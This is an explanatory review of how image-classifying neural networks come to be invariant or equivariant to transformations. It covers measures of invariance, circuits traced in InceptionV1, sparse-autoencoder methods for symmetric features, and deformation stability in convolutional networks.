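# How Neural Networks Build Invariances, and What It Would Take to Understand It

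## What does it mean for a neural network to be invariant, and how is it measured?

A neural network is invariant to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect its response. A network that labels photographs should give the label "dog" whether the dog faces left or right, in sun or in shade. Direction and lighting are nuisances in this task because they vary between photographs but have no bearing on the label. Engineers build some invariances into a network's design. Others arise during training, and researchers have to measure these because they can't determine them from the design.

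### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It is made of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output.

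The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. A computer runs the network on examples with known labels, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

Convolutional networks have a structure suited to images. A convolution applies the same small set of weights, the filter, at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the picture. This sharing of weights is a form of weight tying. Each filter produces one channel, a map with one activation per position, and in these networks "unit" usually means a whole channel. Pooling combines several activations into one, typically by taking their maximum or average, either across positions (spatial pooling) or across channels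 (channel pooling).

Data augmentation adds rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copies of each training example, with the same label, and leaves the architecture unchanged.

### Invariance, equivariance and a four-pixel image

A network or any part of one, f, is invariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x, where gx is the transformed input. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every x, which means that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output.

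A four-pixel image can illustrate both equivariance and invariance. Its pixels have values (0,1,3,0) and form a ring, so the right-hand neighbour of the last pixel is the first. The filter (1,2) adds each pixel to twice its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0+2=2, 1+6=7, 3+0=3 and 0+0=0, or (2,7,3,0). If the image is shifted one step to the right, to (0,0,1,3), the same filter gives (0,2,7,3). This is the earlier result shifted one step to the right, because the convolution is equivariant to shifts. A pooling unit that takes the maximum of these results gives 7 for both images, and for the other two shifts as well, because the maximum is invariant to shifts.

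In f(gx) = g f(x), the g on the right need not be the same operation as the g on the left. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, give the example of a network in which rotating the input shifts the activations sideways. Equivariance in this wider sense requires only a fixed rule that turns f(x) into f(gx) for every x. Invariance is the special case in which the rule leaves f(x) unchanged.

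The four shifts of the ring (by zero, one, two or three steps) form a symmetry group. Doing one shift after another is equivalent to a single shift in the set, the shift by zero changes nothing, and each shift can be undone by a shift in the set. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce, so the orbit of (0,1,3,0) has four images. Two different orbits have no images in common. A function is invariant if it takes a single value on each orbit.

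Many changes that matter in practice do not form a group. One example, mentioned in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015), is the change in pictures of a solid object as it rotates in space. A photograph of the front of a dog does not contain the information needed to compute a photograph of its back, so no operation on images can perform the rotation, let alone one with an inverse. People still speak of invariance to viewpoint, by which they mean that the response stays the same across a set of photographs.

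The same paper calculates how much an invariance can reduce the number of examples needed for learning. Suppose each image is p pixels on a side and contains an object k pixels wide, anywhere on a plain background. Moving every object to the centre first would let a linear learning method reach the same accuracy with (p/k)² times fewer examples. For a 10-pixel object in a 100-pixel image, that is a factor of 100. An invariant representation has the same effect.

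### Why invariance alone is worthless

A function that outputs 7 for every image is invariant to shifts and every other transformation, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish between images. Anselmi and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, selectivity, which means that two inputs get the same response only if they belong to the same orbit. A representation with both properties gives two images the same response exactly when one is a transformed copy of the other.

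The pooling unit in the example is invariant to shifts but only partly selective. The image (0,3,2,0) is not a shifted copy of (0,1,3,0), yet the filter turns it into (6,7,2,0), and the maximum is again 7. Replacing the maximum with the sum separates these two images (12 against 15). But the sum equals three times the total brightness of the image, so it stays the same however the pixels are rearranged. It is therefore more invariant than the maximum here, but it fails to separate (0,1,3,0) from its mirror image (0,3,1,0). The sum is 12 for both, whereas the maximum is 7 for the first and 6 for the second.

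A single invariant number is rarely selective, but many together can be. Anselmi and colleagues' general method is to take any measurement of an image, apply it to every member of the image's orbit, and average the results. Moving the image along its orbit only reorders the terms, so the average doesn't change. Convolution followed by average pooling does this for shifts, with the filter serving as the measurement's template. Anselmi and colleagues prove that for compact groups, a broad class that includes the rotations of a plane, a rich enough collection of such averages is selective as well as invariant if a nonlinear function is applied to each measurement before averaging.

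A classifier should keep only the distinctions that matter for its task, which requires far less than full selectivity. For example, it has to give the same label to two different dogs, even though no rotation or shift turns one into the other. For a single unit, this only means responding strongly to its feature and weakly to most other things, and continuing to do so under the transformation.

### Outputs, layers and units

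"The network is invariant" can refer to its output, a whole layer or a single unit, and one of these can be invariant when another is not. In the four-pixel network, the output is exactly invariant to shifts, but the convolutional layer underneath changes with every shift, which a test of the output alone would not detect.

The dependence runs one way. If every activation in a layer stays fixed under a transformation, and no connection bypasses that layer, then everything computed from it stays fixed too. An invariant output implies no such thing about the layers before it. They may be equivariant, as here, or their changes may happen to cancel at the last step. (*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, a theoretical paper of 2026, concerns when a symmetry of the whole function has to appear in each layer.)

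Invariance at the output can be measured on the top label or on the scores for each label. The scores can change a good deal under rotation without changing the top label, so a network may be invariant in its decisions but not in its confidence. Many studies only track accuracy as the input rotates or shifts, which mixes invariance with how accurate the network is on unchanged inputs. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant and How Should We Measure This?* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that the meaning of "invariant" depends heavily on context, and proposes metrics that separate invariance from accuracy.

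### Dividing one change by another

The usual way to measure a unit's invariance is to transform the input and divide the resulting change in activation by how much the activation differs between different inputs. Without the division, a unit whose activations range from 0 to 1000 will seem less invariant than one whose activations range from 0 to 1, and a dead unit that always gives the same value will look perfectly invariant.

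Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) used firing rates to measure invariance in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They set a threshold for each hidden unit so that it fired, meaning it exceeded the threshold, for about one per cent of random inputs. Then they took the inputs that excited the unit most, transformed them slightly, and counted how often it still fired. The score is the second rate divided by the first. A unit that always fires scores 1, and a unit that fires for every transformed copy of the inputs that excite it most scores about 100. The transformed copies were neighbouring frames of natural video, up to five frames away at sixty frames a second. Single-layer networks scored 25.88 without any constraint on their weights or activations and 32.41 with the best constraints.

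Quiroga and colleagues use variances instead of firing rates, so their measure needs no threshold. The values of a single activation form a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. The variance along a row measures how much the activation changes as one image is transformed, and the variance down a column measures how much it differs between images that have undergone the same transformation. Their measure, normalized variance, is the average row variance divided by the average column variance.

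The four-pixel network can serve as an example. Let image A be (0,1,3,0), as before, and let image B be (0,1,1,0), which the filter turns into (2,3,1,0). For each of the four shifts, the table shows two activations: the first position of the convolutional layer and the maximum.

| | No shift | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right | Variance along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position, image A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8.67 |
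| First position, image B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| *Variance down the column* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | |
| Maximum, image A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Maximum, image B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| *Variance down the column* | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | |

For the first position, the row variances average 5.17 and the column variances 2.5, so the ratio is about 2.07. Shifting the image produces about twice as much variance in this activation as swapping one image for the other. For the maximum, the ratio is 0/8 = 0, which is perfect invariance. A value near 1 means that the transformation affects the activation about as much as the choice of image does. A dead unit gives 0/0, and Quiroga and colleagues set the ratio to 1 in this case, "as a compromise", so that the unit does not count as invariant.

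This number is easy to misread because it depends on the images used and penalizes equivariance. Testing the same unit on a more varied collection will usually increase the denominator, making the unit look more invariant. The other three positions in the convolutional layer also score 2.07, so the layer as a whole scores poorly even though its response to a shift is perfectly orderly.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 thesis, uses a different denominator. It divides the network's response to a transformation by its response to a generic change of the same size, which is the idea behind relative stability to deformation.

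### The 2023 study and its invariance profiles

Quiroga and colleagues applied their measure mainly to a small, conventional convolutional network with convolutional, max-pooling and fully connected layers (where every unit takes input from every activation in the layer before). They trained it on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They used three sets of 25 transformations, covering rotations, changes of scale and shifts, and augmented the training data with the same set they later used for the measurement. The networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on MNIST and more than 75 per cent on CIFAR10.

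To validate the measure, they first tested it on networks trained with stronger augmentation. It rated these networks as more invariant, with most of the increase in the fully connected layers. The 2009 firing-rate score did not show this increase, and in many cases it rated the augmented networks as *less* invariant. The comparison is a little unfair to the older score, because they saved memory by estimating its thresholds from a normal distribution instead of computing them exactly. They also tried analysis of variance, a standard statistical test, which classified almost every activation as non-invariant. The test is too strict to be very useful here, because real networks are invariant only to a degree.

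Averaging the measure over each layer gives a network a profile from first layer to last. Thirty copies of the network trained from different random initial weights had nearly the same profile, but the profile changed with the dataset and the kind of transformation. During training, it settled after the first one or two epochs. The early convolutional layers hardly changed, while the last convolutional layers and the fully connected layers changed more, mostly towards greater invariance.

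The paper supports its claim that the networks are similar with an Anderson–Darling test, whose null hypothesis is that all thirty networks share one distribution of values in a given layer. Nearly all the p-values were tiny, which the paper treats as evidence of similarity. But a tiny p-value is normally evidence against the null hypothesis, so the test, if anything, suggests that the networks differ. With thirty networks and many units, it may well be detecting differences too small to matter. The better evidence for similarity is the plotted spread between networks, which is very small in most layers.

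The profile is also a coarse summary, since two networks can have the same average in every layer and still differ in which units are invariant and how they become invariant. Thirty untrained networks also had profiles nearly identical to each other, though different from those of the trained networks. Some of the agreement among trained networks must therefore come from the architecture and from averaging over many units, rather than from learning. The study supports the narrower conclusion that, for one small design, the dataset and the transformation affect how invariance is spread over the layers much more than the random initialization does.

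### What later measures add

Averaging over single units can miss an invariance that several units carry together, whichever denominator is used. Suppose a transformation swaps the activations of two units, from 3 and 5 to 5 and 3. Each unit has changed, but their sum has not, and a later layer can use the sum. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, object to unit-by-unit measures for this reason and compare whole layers. Their method looks for pairs of weighted combinations of positions in a layer's map, one applied to the original images and the other to the transformed images, whose values correlate as strongly as possible. The equivariance score is the average of these correlations, and a high score means that the spatial information has survived, perhaps in a rearranged form. The invariance score also requires both combinations in a pair to use the same weights, which rules out rearrangement.

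For a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) on photographs in 100 classes, the equivariance score fell with depth from about 0.95 in the early layers, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within ten epochs, which fits the early settling in the 2023 study. Augmentation raised equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer, so a network can gain one without losing the other. By contrast, the invariance score of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 for most of its depth.

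Researchers have long observed that invariance rises with depth, but the pattern varies between studies. Goodfellow and colleagues found only a modest rise in stacked autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input, one layer at a time) and a large one in a convolutional design with pooling. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) describes earlier work on rotations, rescalings and flips in which equivariance fell with depth but invariance peaked in the middle layers. These studies used different networks, transformations and definitions of the score, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results. For convolutional classifiers, it is a fair rule of thumb that invariance grows with depth, but it doesn't always hold.

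Measuring equivariance is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the hidden activations should transform. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing patterns of similarity. The method records how similar each pair of inputs in a batch is according to the layer's activations, then does the same for the rotated batch. If rotating the input only rotates, reflects or permutes the activations, the two patterns match perfectly and the score is 1. The convolutional layer of the four-pixel network would score 1 for every shift, whereas the variance ratio gave it 2.07. A score below 1 rules out this type of equivariance, but a score of 1 does not prove equivariance or distinguish it from invariance. The paper also shows that the equivariance score of Lin and colleagues drops wrongly for networks in which a rotation mixes the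 channels as well as moving the positions.

Quiroga and colleagues compared the errors under rotation of four networks that take sets of points in the plane as input. One was exactly equivariant by construction, one was trained with augmentation, one was trained without it, and one was untrained. On an existing error measure, the Lie derivative, which is based on the response to an infinitesimally small rotation, the untrained network had the lowest error (0.25) and the exactly equivariant network had the highest (1.00). The exactly equivariant network did badly because the calculation assumed the wrong rule for how its output should transform. The untrained network did well because its output was nearly constant, and the Lie-derivative error is divided by the *size* of the output, which can be large even when the output barely varies. Dividing by how much the output varies between inputs,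 as Quiroga and colleagues do, protects against this because that variation is also small in a nearly constant network.

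## Which circuits turn pose-specific detectors into a pose-invariant one?

Normalized variance and similar measures show how invariant a unit is. To find out how it became invariant, researchers trace the weights that lead into it. The best-known result of this kind is a circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose classes include about a hundred dog breeds, and many of its units respond to dogs or parts of dogs.

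### The dog-head circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces this circuit through four layers. The first three contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, evidence for a left-facing head excites later units in the left pathway and inhibits those in the right, and vice versa. In the last layer, some units have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases", meaning that the circuit detects each version of a thing separately and then combines the detectors into one invariant unit.

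Every connection in the circuit is a convolution, so its weights also depend on relative position. Some units respond to a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side of the neck. In the last step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the invariant unit from regions that extend in different directions from the centre, which brings the two snouts to the same point.

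Nobody programmed the network to treat left and right as separate cases. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent found a circuit that does, because a much simpler solution was available. A unit could add up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout, wherever they are. It would be invariant to the direction of the head, but it would respond just as strongly to a jumble of the same parts, making it as unselective as the sum in the four-pixel example.

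Olah and colleagues note that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right ones. The invariant units may therefore get some of their response from something closer to a jumble of parts, and the diagram of two pathways does not show how much. One could find out by cutting those two pathways and measuring how much of the response remained. Olah and colleagues left this kind of test, editing the weights to check their account, to a later article.

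### A toy detector

Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, respectively, at some position in the image. The two pathways compute L = ReLU(l − r) and R = ReLU(r − l), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The invariant unit outputs L + R, while a jumble detector outputs l + r.

| Evidence (l, r) | L | R | Union, L + R | Jumble, l + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
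| (5, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 5) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Flipping the image swaps l and r, which swaps L and R. The pair (L, R) is therefore equivariant to flips, and the sum L + R is invariant. The jumble detector is also invariant, but it doesn't distinguish a proper head from the third case, where half the parts are in place for each direction.

Separate detectors could reject the third case without inhibition. If each side has a threshold of 4, the output is ReLU(l − 4) + ReLU(r − 4), and the three inputs give 1, 1 and 0. The effect of inhibition only becomes clear with an input such as (5, 5), for which the thresholds give 2 and the mutually inhibiting pathways give 0. Olah and colleagues therefore describe the dog-head circuit as having some of the properties of XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

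Full inhibition would work poorly on real photographs, since a dog looking straight at the camera might provide equal evidence for both directions, and the two sides would then cancel out. Weaker inhibition preserves some of the response. If each side subtracts only half of the other's value, (3, 3) gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, compared with 4.5 for (5, 1).

*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a self-described rough note, compares the circuit to a "toggle switch" in gene networks. In a toggle switch, each of two genes promotes its own activity and suppresses the other's, so a small initial lead grows until only one gene is active. The genes act on each other repeatedly, but activations in InceptionV1 pass through each layer once, so the comparison treats each layer as one round of this interaction.

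Suppose each layer doubles a pathway's value and subtracts the other pathway's. Evidence of (5, 4) becomes (6, 3) in the next layer and (9, 0) in the one after that, so the contrast sharpens. A tie of (3, 3) stays at (3, 3) because there is no difference to amplify. The note describes its analogies as speculative, and adds that biologists' usual methods for finding such patterns are hard to apply to neural networks because those methods assume networks with few connections.

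### From invariant to equivariant and back

The left-facing and right-facing head detectors form a family of two. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many larger families in InceptionV1, whose members detect rotated, resized, recoloured or flipped versions of the same thing. For example, ten curve detectors each respond to curves in a different orientation. As a curve rotates, one detector's activation falls and the next one's rises, so rotating the image has roughly the same effect as reordering the units. Rotated families are common in the early layers, while mirror-image pairs become common in the middle layers.

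Three types of circuit connect these families. They differ in whether the inputs, the outputs or both change when the image is transformed.

An *invariant-to-equivariant* circuit creates a family from units that do not depend on orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area, such as the edge of a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background. The paper factorizes the weights leading into these units, which means finding a few patterns that combine to reproduce most of the weights. This gave two groups of earlier units, one responding to fine detail and one to smoothness. On artificial textures, the responses of both groups depended on how fine the texture was and depended little on its orientation.

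Every detector in the family uses the same two groups. Fine detail excites the detector and smoothness inhibits it on one side of its field, and the signs are reversed on the other side. Rotating this arrangement of weights gives the other detectors. Suppose the left half of a patch scores 3 for fine detail and 0 for smoothness, and the right half scores 0 for fine detail and 3 for smoothness. A detector for "fine on the left" computes (3 − 0) + (3 − 0) = 6, while its opposite gets −6, which ReLU turns into 0. Rotating the patch by 180 degrees swaps the two values. One earlier unit did not fit neatly into this scheme because it already responded to contrasts between textures, but its weights suggest that it contributes mainly as a fine-detail detector.

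An *equivariant-to-invariant* circuit, by contrast, combines detectors for different orientations into a unit that responds almost equally at any orientation. InceptionV1 has a family of colour contrast detectors that respond to green on one side and purple on the other, each at a different orientation. Units in a later layer combine them to detect a green spot surrounded by purple, or the reverse. At the right-hand edge of a green spot, green is on the left and purple is on the right, so the detector for that orientation should excite the green-spot unit from there. The detector for the opposite orientation should excite it from the left-hand edge, and so on around the circle. Rotating the image changes which detectors respond at each point but barely changes the unit's total input.

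Olah and colleagues point out that the colour circuit's weight pattern is the transpose of the high-low frequency circuit's. If the weights between two layers are written as a table with a row for each output unit and a column for each input unit, transposing the table swaps its rows and columns. In the high-low circuit, one input connects to many outputs through weights rotated to match each output, while in the colour circuit, many inputs connect to one output through weights rotated to match each input. The last step of the dog-head circuit follows the colour circuit's pattern, with weights flipped instead of rotated.

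One type can also directly follow the other. Many of the boundary detectors in the layer after the high-low frequency detectors have nearly the same weights for "fine on the left" and "fine on the right". Adding the two activations in the example above gives 6 whichever side of the patch is fine, so this is another small union over cases.

In an *equivariant-to-equivariant* circuit, the inputs and outputs both belong to families. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors mostly from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each receives positive weights from early detectors with the same orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The next curve detector has the same weights, but rotated. Each connection therefore depends on the angle between its input and output, not on the orientation of either. Four early detectors and four later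 ones, spaced 90 degrees apart, have sixteen connections between them. If the symmetry were exact, they would have only four different weight patterns, one for each relative angle.

The same circuit can be of different types for different transformations. Colour contrast detectors also feed line detectors. A change of colour across the line excites these detectors and a change along it inhibits them, whatever the hue. The circuit is therefore equivariant-to-invariant for hue, but it is equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation because the line detectors have orientations.

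### How typical are these circuits?

The published diagrams show the tidiest cases. Olah and colleagues chose their hue detectors because the circuit between them was straightforward, and they chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easier to see. A family can lack a member, and one unit's connections may differ slightly from the others'. Treating a family as exactly equivariant would hide these exceptions.

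To check that they had not misread InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on it, with rotation symmetry built in. Weight tying forced half of the network's units to come in sixteen rotated copies and made the other half invariant to rotation. The network's accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it, but it learned counterparts to several families of detectors in InceptionV1, including those for curves, object boundaries, sharp protruding curves and fur that parts in a particular direction.

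The features that the network learned in rotated copies were largely ones the researchers had already identified as rotated families in an ordinary network. This match is the useful evidence, since the design guaranteed the copies themselves. However, the researchers judged the resemblance from images of what each unit responds to, and they compared features rather than weights.

Most of this evidence also comes from one model, and the high-low frequency detectors are the best-supported exception. Schubert and colleagues found similar families of detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. When they factorized the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, they found the same two components, fine detail and smoothness. There is no comparable evidence for the dog-head circuit. *Zoom In* describes its evidence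 that features and circuits recur across models as anecdotal, and that evidence mostly concerns simple features in early layers.

### Phase invariance in VGG-19

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) used another method to find invariance in the early layers of a different classifier, VGG-19. The study examined invariance to phase, which is where the stripes fall in a striped pattern. A unit is phase-invariant if its activation at a single position stays the same as the stripes slide past. Convolution does not provide this invariance because it is only equivariant to shifts.

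The idea comes from neuroscience. Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes with a certain orientation, width and phase, while complex cells respond to stripes with a certain orientation and width at any phase. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered complex cells in cats, proposed that a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells with different phases. Such a cell computes a union over cases, where the cases are phases instead of poses.

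A later account, the energy model, needs only two filters, whose preferred phases are 90 degrees apart. If the stripes have strength a and phase φ, the filters output a cos φ and a sin φ. Their squares add up to a²(cos² φ + sin² φ) = a², which does not depend on the phase. By contrast, a cell that pools a limited number of simple cells is only approximately invariant.

The usual way to study a unit is to start from noise and adjust the image until the unit responds as strongly as possible. For an imperfect complex cell, this tends to produce the same striped image every time, as it would for a simple cell, so the invariance goes unnoticed. Cadena and colleagues instead generated several images at once. They optimized each image to excite the unit and look natural, and the whole set to increase the distance between its two most similar images. They then increased the weight on distance as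 far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum.

They use the smallest distance because rewarding the average distance would not spread the images out. Half the images could settle at one phase and half at the opposite phase, which gives a high average but only two different images.

For the 256 units in one early layer of VGG-19, this procedure increased the smallest distance by a factor of 2 to 100. Units in a network with the same architecture but random weights were far less invariant, so the invariance must come largely from training. Some units responded to textures. One, for example, responded to a dark grid whatever the position and orientation of its lines, as long as the grid's scale and the colour of its lines stayed the same. Others responded to a shape in a particular place but tolerated small local distortions.

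Cadena and colleagues measured a unit's phase invariance by generating a texture twice as large as the image patch the unit responds to and trying to make every crop of it excite the unit. This worked for the texture units but not for the shape units. Across many layers, units with high phase invariance tended to have low tolerance of local distortions.

ResNet-50 had almost no phase-invariant units in the layers examined, although it was trained on the same photographs as VGG-19 and was about as accurate. This counts against any claim that trained networks generally share the same early mechanisms, even if some features, such as curve detectors, recur. The method shows which images excite a unit, but not which weights are responsible. A phase-invariant unit in VGG-19 may pool phase-specific units, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells, but the images alone cannot establish this.

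### Features that do not fit in single units

Tracing a circuit from unit to unit works best when each unit represents one feature, but *Zoom In* describes units that represent more than one. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features than it has units. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

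Superposition makes unions over cases harder to recognize. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its diagram would look much like that of the invariant dog-head unit, with separate inputs that can each activate it. Left-facing and right-facing heads are versions of the same thing, unlike cat faces and the fronts of cars, but a researcher has to judge this from what the inputs mean and how later layers use the unit's output.

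Sparse autoencoders can separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a layer in a larger one. It learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the early layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps in the family of single-unit detectors. Some of these were spread over several units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers as well.

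With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, researchers still have to work out which features are rotated copies of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, instead builds the transformations into the dictionary. The group crosscoder takes the activations for an unchanged image and learns to predict the activations for 32 versions of it (sixteen rotations and the mirror image of each), so every feature in the dictionary has 32 blocks, one for each version.

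If two of a feature's blocks are the same, the corresponding transformations affect the feature in the same way, so the blocks show its symmetry. To compare two features, Gorton reorders the blocks of one in every way that a rotation or flip allows and keeps the best match. Two curve detectors with different orientations then count as closely related, although their activations may involve different units.

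In one early layer of InceptionV1, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had previously identified by hand, and these clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the evidence for them is a two-dimensional plot of a single layer, and such plots can make groups look more separate than they are. The blocks of a curve feature matched only after a full turn, while those of a line feature matched after half a turn. A line looks the same upside down, so geometry predicts this difference, which makes it more convincing than the clusters.

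*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) addresses a related problem. Rotating an image changes the network's activations, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a different feature for the same object in every orientation. Erdogan and Lucic train theirs to describe all orientations of an image with the same features. Separately, they learn a matrix that predicts how a rotation changes the activations. The same matrix is used for every image, and applying it twice predicts the effect of two rotations.

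The matrix only works if a rotation has a roughly linear effect on the activations. Erdogan and Lucic tested this by measuring R², the share of the variance in the rotated activations that the matrix's predictions account for. As a baseline, they also calculated R² for the prediction that rotation changes nothing. The table below shows their results for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The last column shows the share of the change that the matrix explains, which is its improvement over the baseline divided by the largest possible improvement.

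| Network and images | R² if nothing changes | R² with the matrix | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network, simple shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

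The matrix captures nearly all of the change in the two small networks, which had learned to reproduce pictures of simple shapes. In the larger networks for galaxies and blood cells, more than half of the change remains unexplained, and the R² values are high mostly because many activations barely changed.

Erdogan and Lucic first tested their autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features. When many features were packed into few dimensions, the equivariant autoencoders recovered the true features better than the alternatives, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The true features of real networks aren't known, so Erdogan and Lucic instead trained simple classifiers on each autoencoder's output. The equivariant autoencoders gave the best results for the shapes, four types of galaxy and eighteen types of blood cell, beating both group crosscoders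 and ordinary autoencoders. For the galaxies and blood cells, they did so despite generally worse reconstruction.

These results show that the method is useful, but they are weaker evidence about how the networks themselves achieve invariance. The autoencoder is trained to give the same description to every orientation, so it may have assembled the invariant features in its dictionary from orientation-specific activity. A group crosscoder raises a similar concern because it ties 32 versions of a feature together by design. Both tools also describe features within a layer without tracing the weights between layers, so neither could identify mutual inhibition like that in the dog-head circuit. Erdogan and Lucic leave how their features interact across layers to future work.

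## How do convolutional networks become insensitive to small deformations of an image?

A dog's head faces left or right, so a network can use a separate detector for each case. Handwriting varies too much for this, because the stretches and bends that distinguish one person's five from another's can combine in endless ways. A smooth, reversible warp of this kind is called a diffeomorphism. It is like pulling on a picture printed on a rubber sheet without tearing or folding the rubber.

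### Bruna and Mallat's hypothesis

A classifier should not ignore warps altogether, because a strong enough one turns a 1 into a 7. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, therefore ask for something weaker than invariance to all warps, namely that a small warp should change the representation only slightly. If τ(u) is the displacement at point u, the warped image has the value x(u − τ(u)) there. Their condition on a representation Φ is

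‖Φ(warped x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · max |∇τ|

where C is a constant and ∇τ measures how quickly the displacement varies from point to point. In a plain shift, every point moves by the same amount, so ∇τ is zero and Φ must not change at all. Any representation that meets the condition is therefore invariant to shifts.

A description of an image can be invariant to shifts but still sensitive to small deformations. For example, a description that records the strength of each frequency in the image, but not the positions of the waves, is invariant to shifts. But stretching the image by 1% turns a wave with 10 cycles across the picture into one with about 9.9, and a wave with 1,000 cycles into one with about 990. The higher frequency changes by about ten cycles, far more than the lower one, so the description changes a great deal although the picture looks the same.

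Shifts of an image have only two degrees of freedom, horizontal and vertical, whereas a warp can move every point differently. *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016) concludes that tolerance of small warps constrains a classifier much more than tolerance of shifts does, so the classifier has less to learn from examples. Mallat adds that nobody knows in advance how much warping a classifier should tolerate, since a warp that preserves one digit's identity may change another's.

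Bruna and Mallat met their condition with hand-chosen wavelets, filters that each respond to detail of a certain size and direction within a small region. Later researchers also credit them with the hypothesis that ordinary networks learn the same stability during training and classify better because of it.

### Relative stability and test error

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested this hypothesis. Their measure compares the effect of a warp with the effect of random noise of equal size. If f(x) is the network's output for image x, τx is the warped image and η is the noise, then

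R = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² ÷ typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

where "typical" means the median over many images and random perturbations. They scale the noise so that it changes the pixel values by as much as the warps do on average. If a warp changes the output by a squared distance of 0.2 and the noise changes it by 4, R is 0.05. A low value means that the network is much less sensitive to warps than to other changes of the same size.

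The warps are sums of sine waves with random amplitudes, and they keep the image's border fixed. Petrini and colleagues set the warps' strength so that pixels near the centre move by about one pixel. With much smaller warps, the result depended on how the software filled in values between pixels.

They measured R for two families of deep convolutional networks, ResNet and EfficientNet, on MNIST, CIFAR10, ImageNet and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Before training, R was close to 1, so the networks were as sensitive to warps as to noise. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1. Augmentation with shifts, crops and flips changed R only mildly. R was about the same in every layer before training and fell steadily with depth afterwards. On CIFAR10, R began to fall once the training set reached about 1,000 images and kept falling as the set grew.

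In a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 64 units, by contrast, R started near 1 and rose during training. Larger training sets changed R so little that Petrini and colleagues think it would take an enormous one to bring it below 1. Convolution alone did not lower R reliably. LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, reached about 0.6 on CIFAR10 but stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

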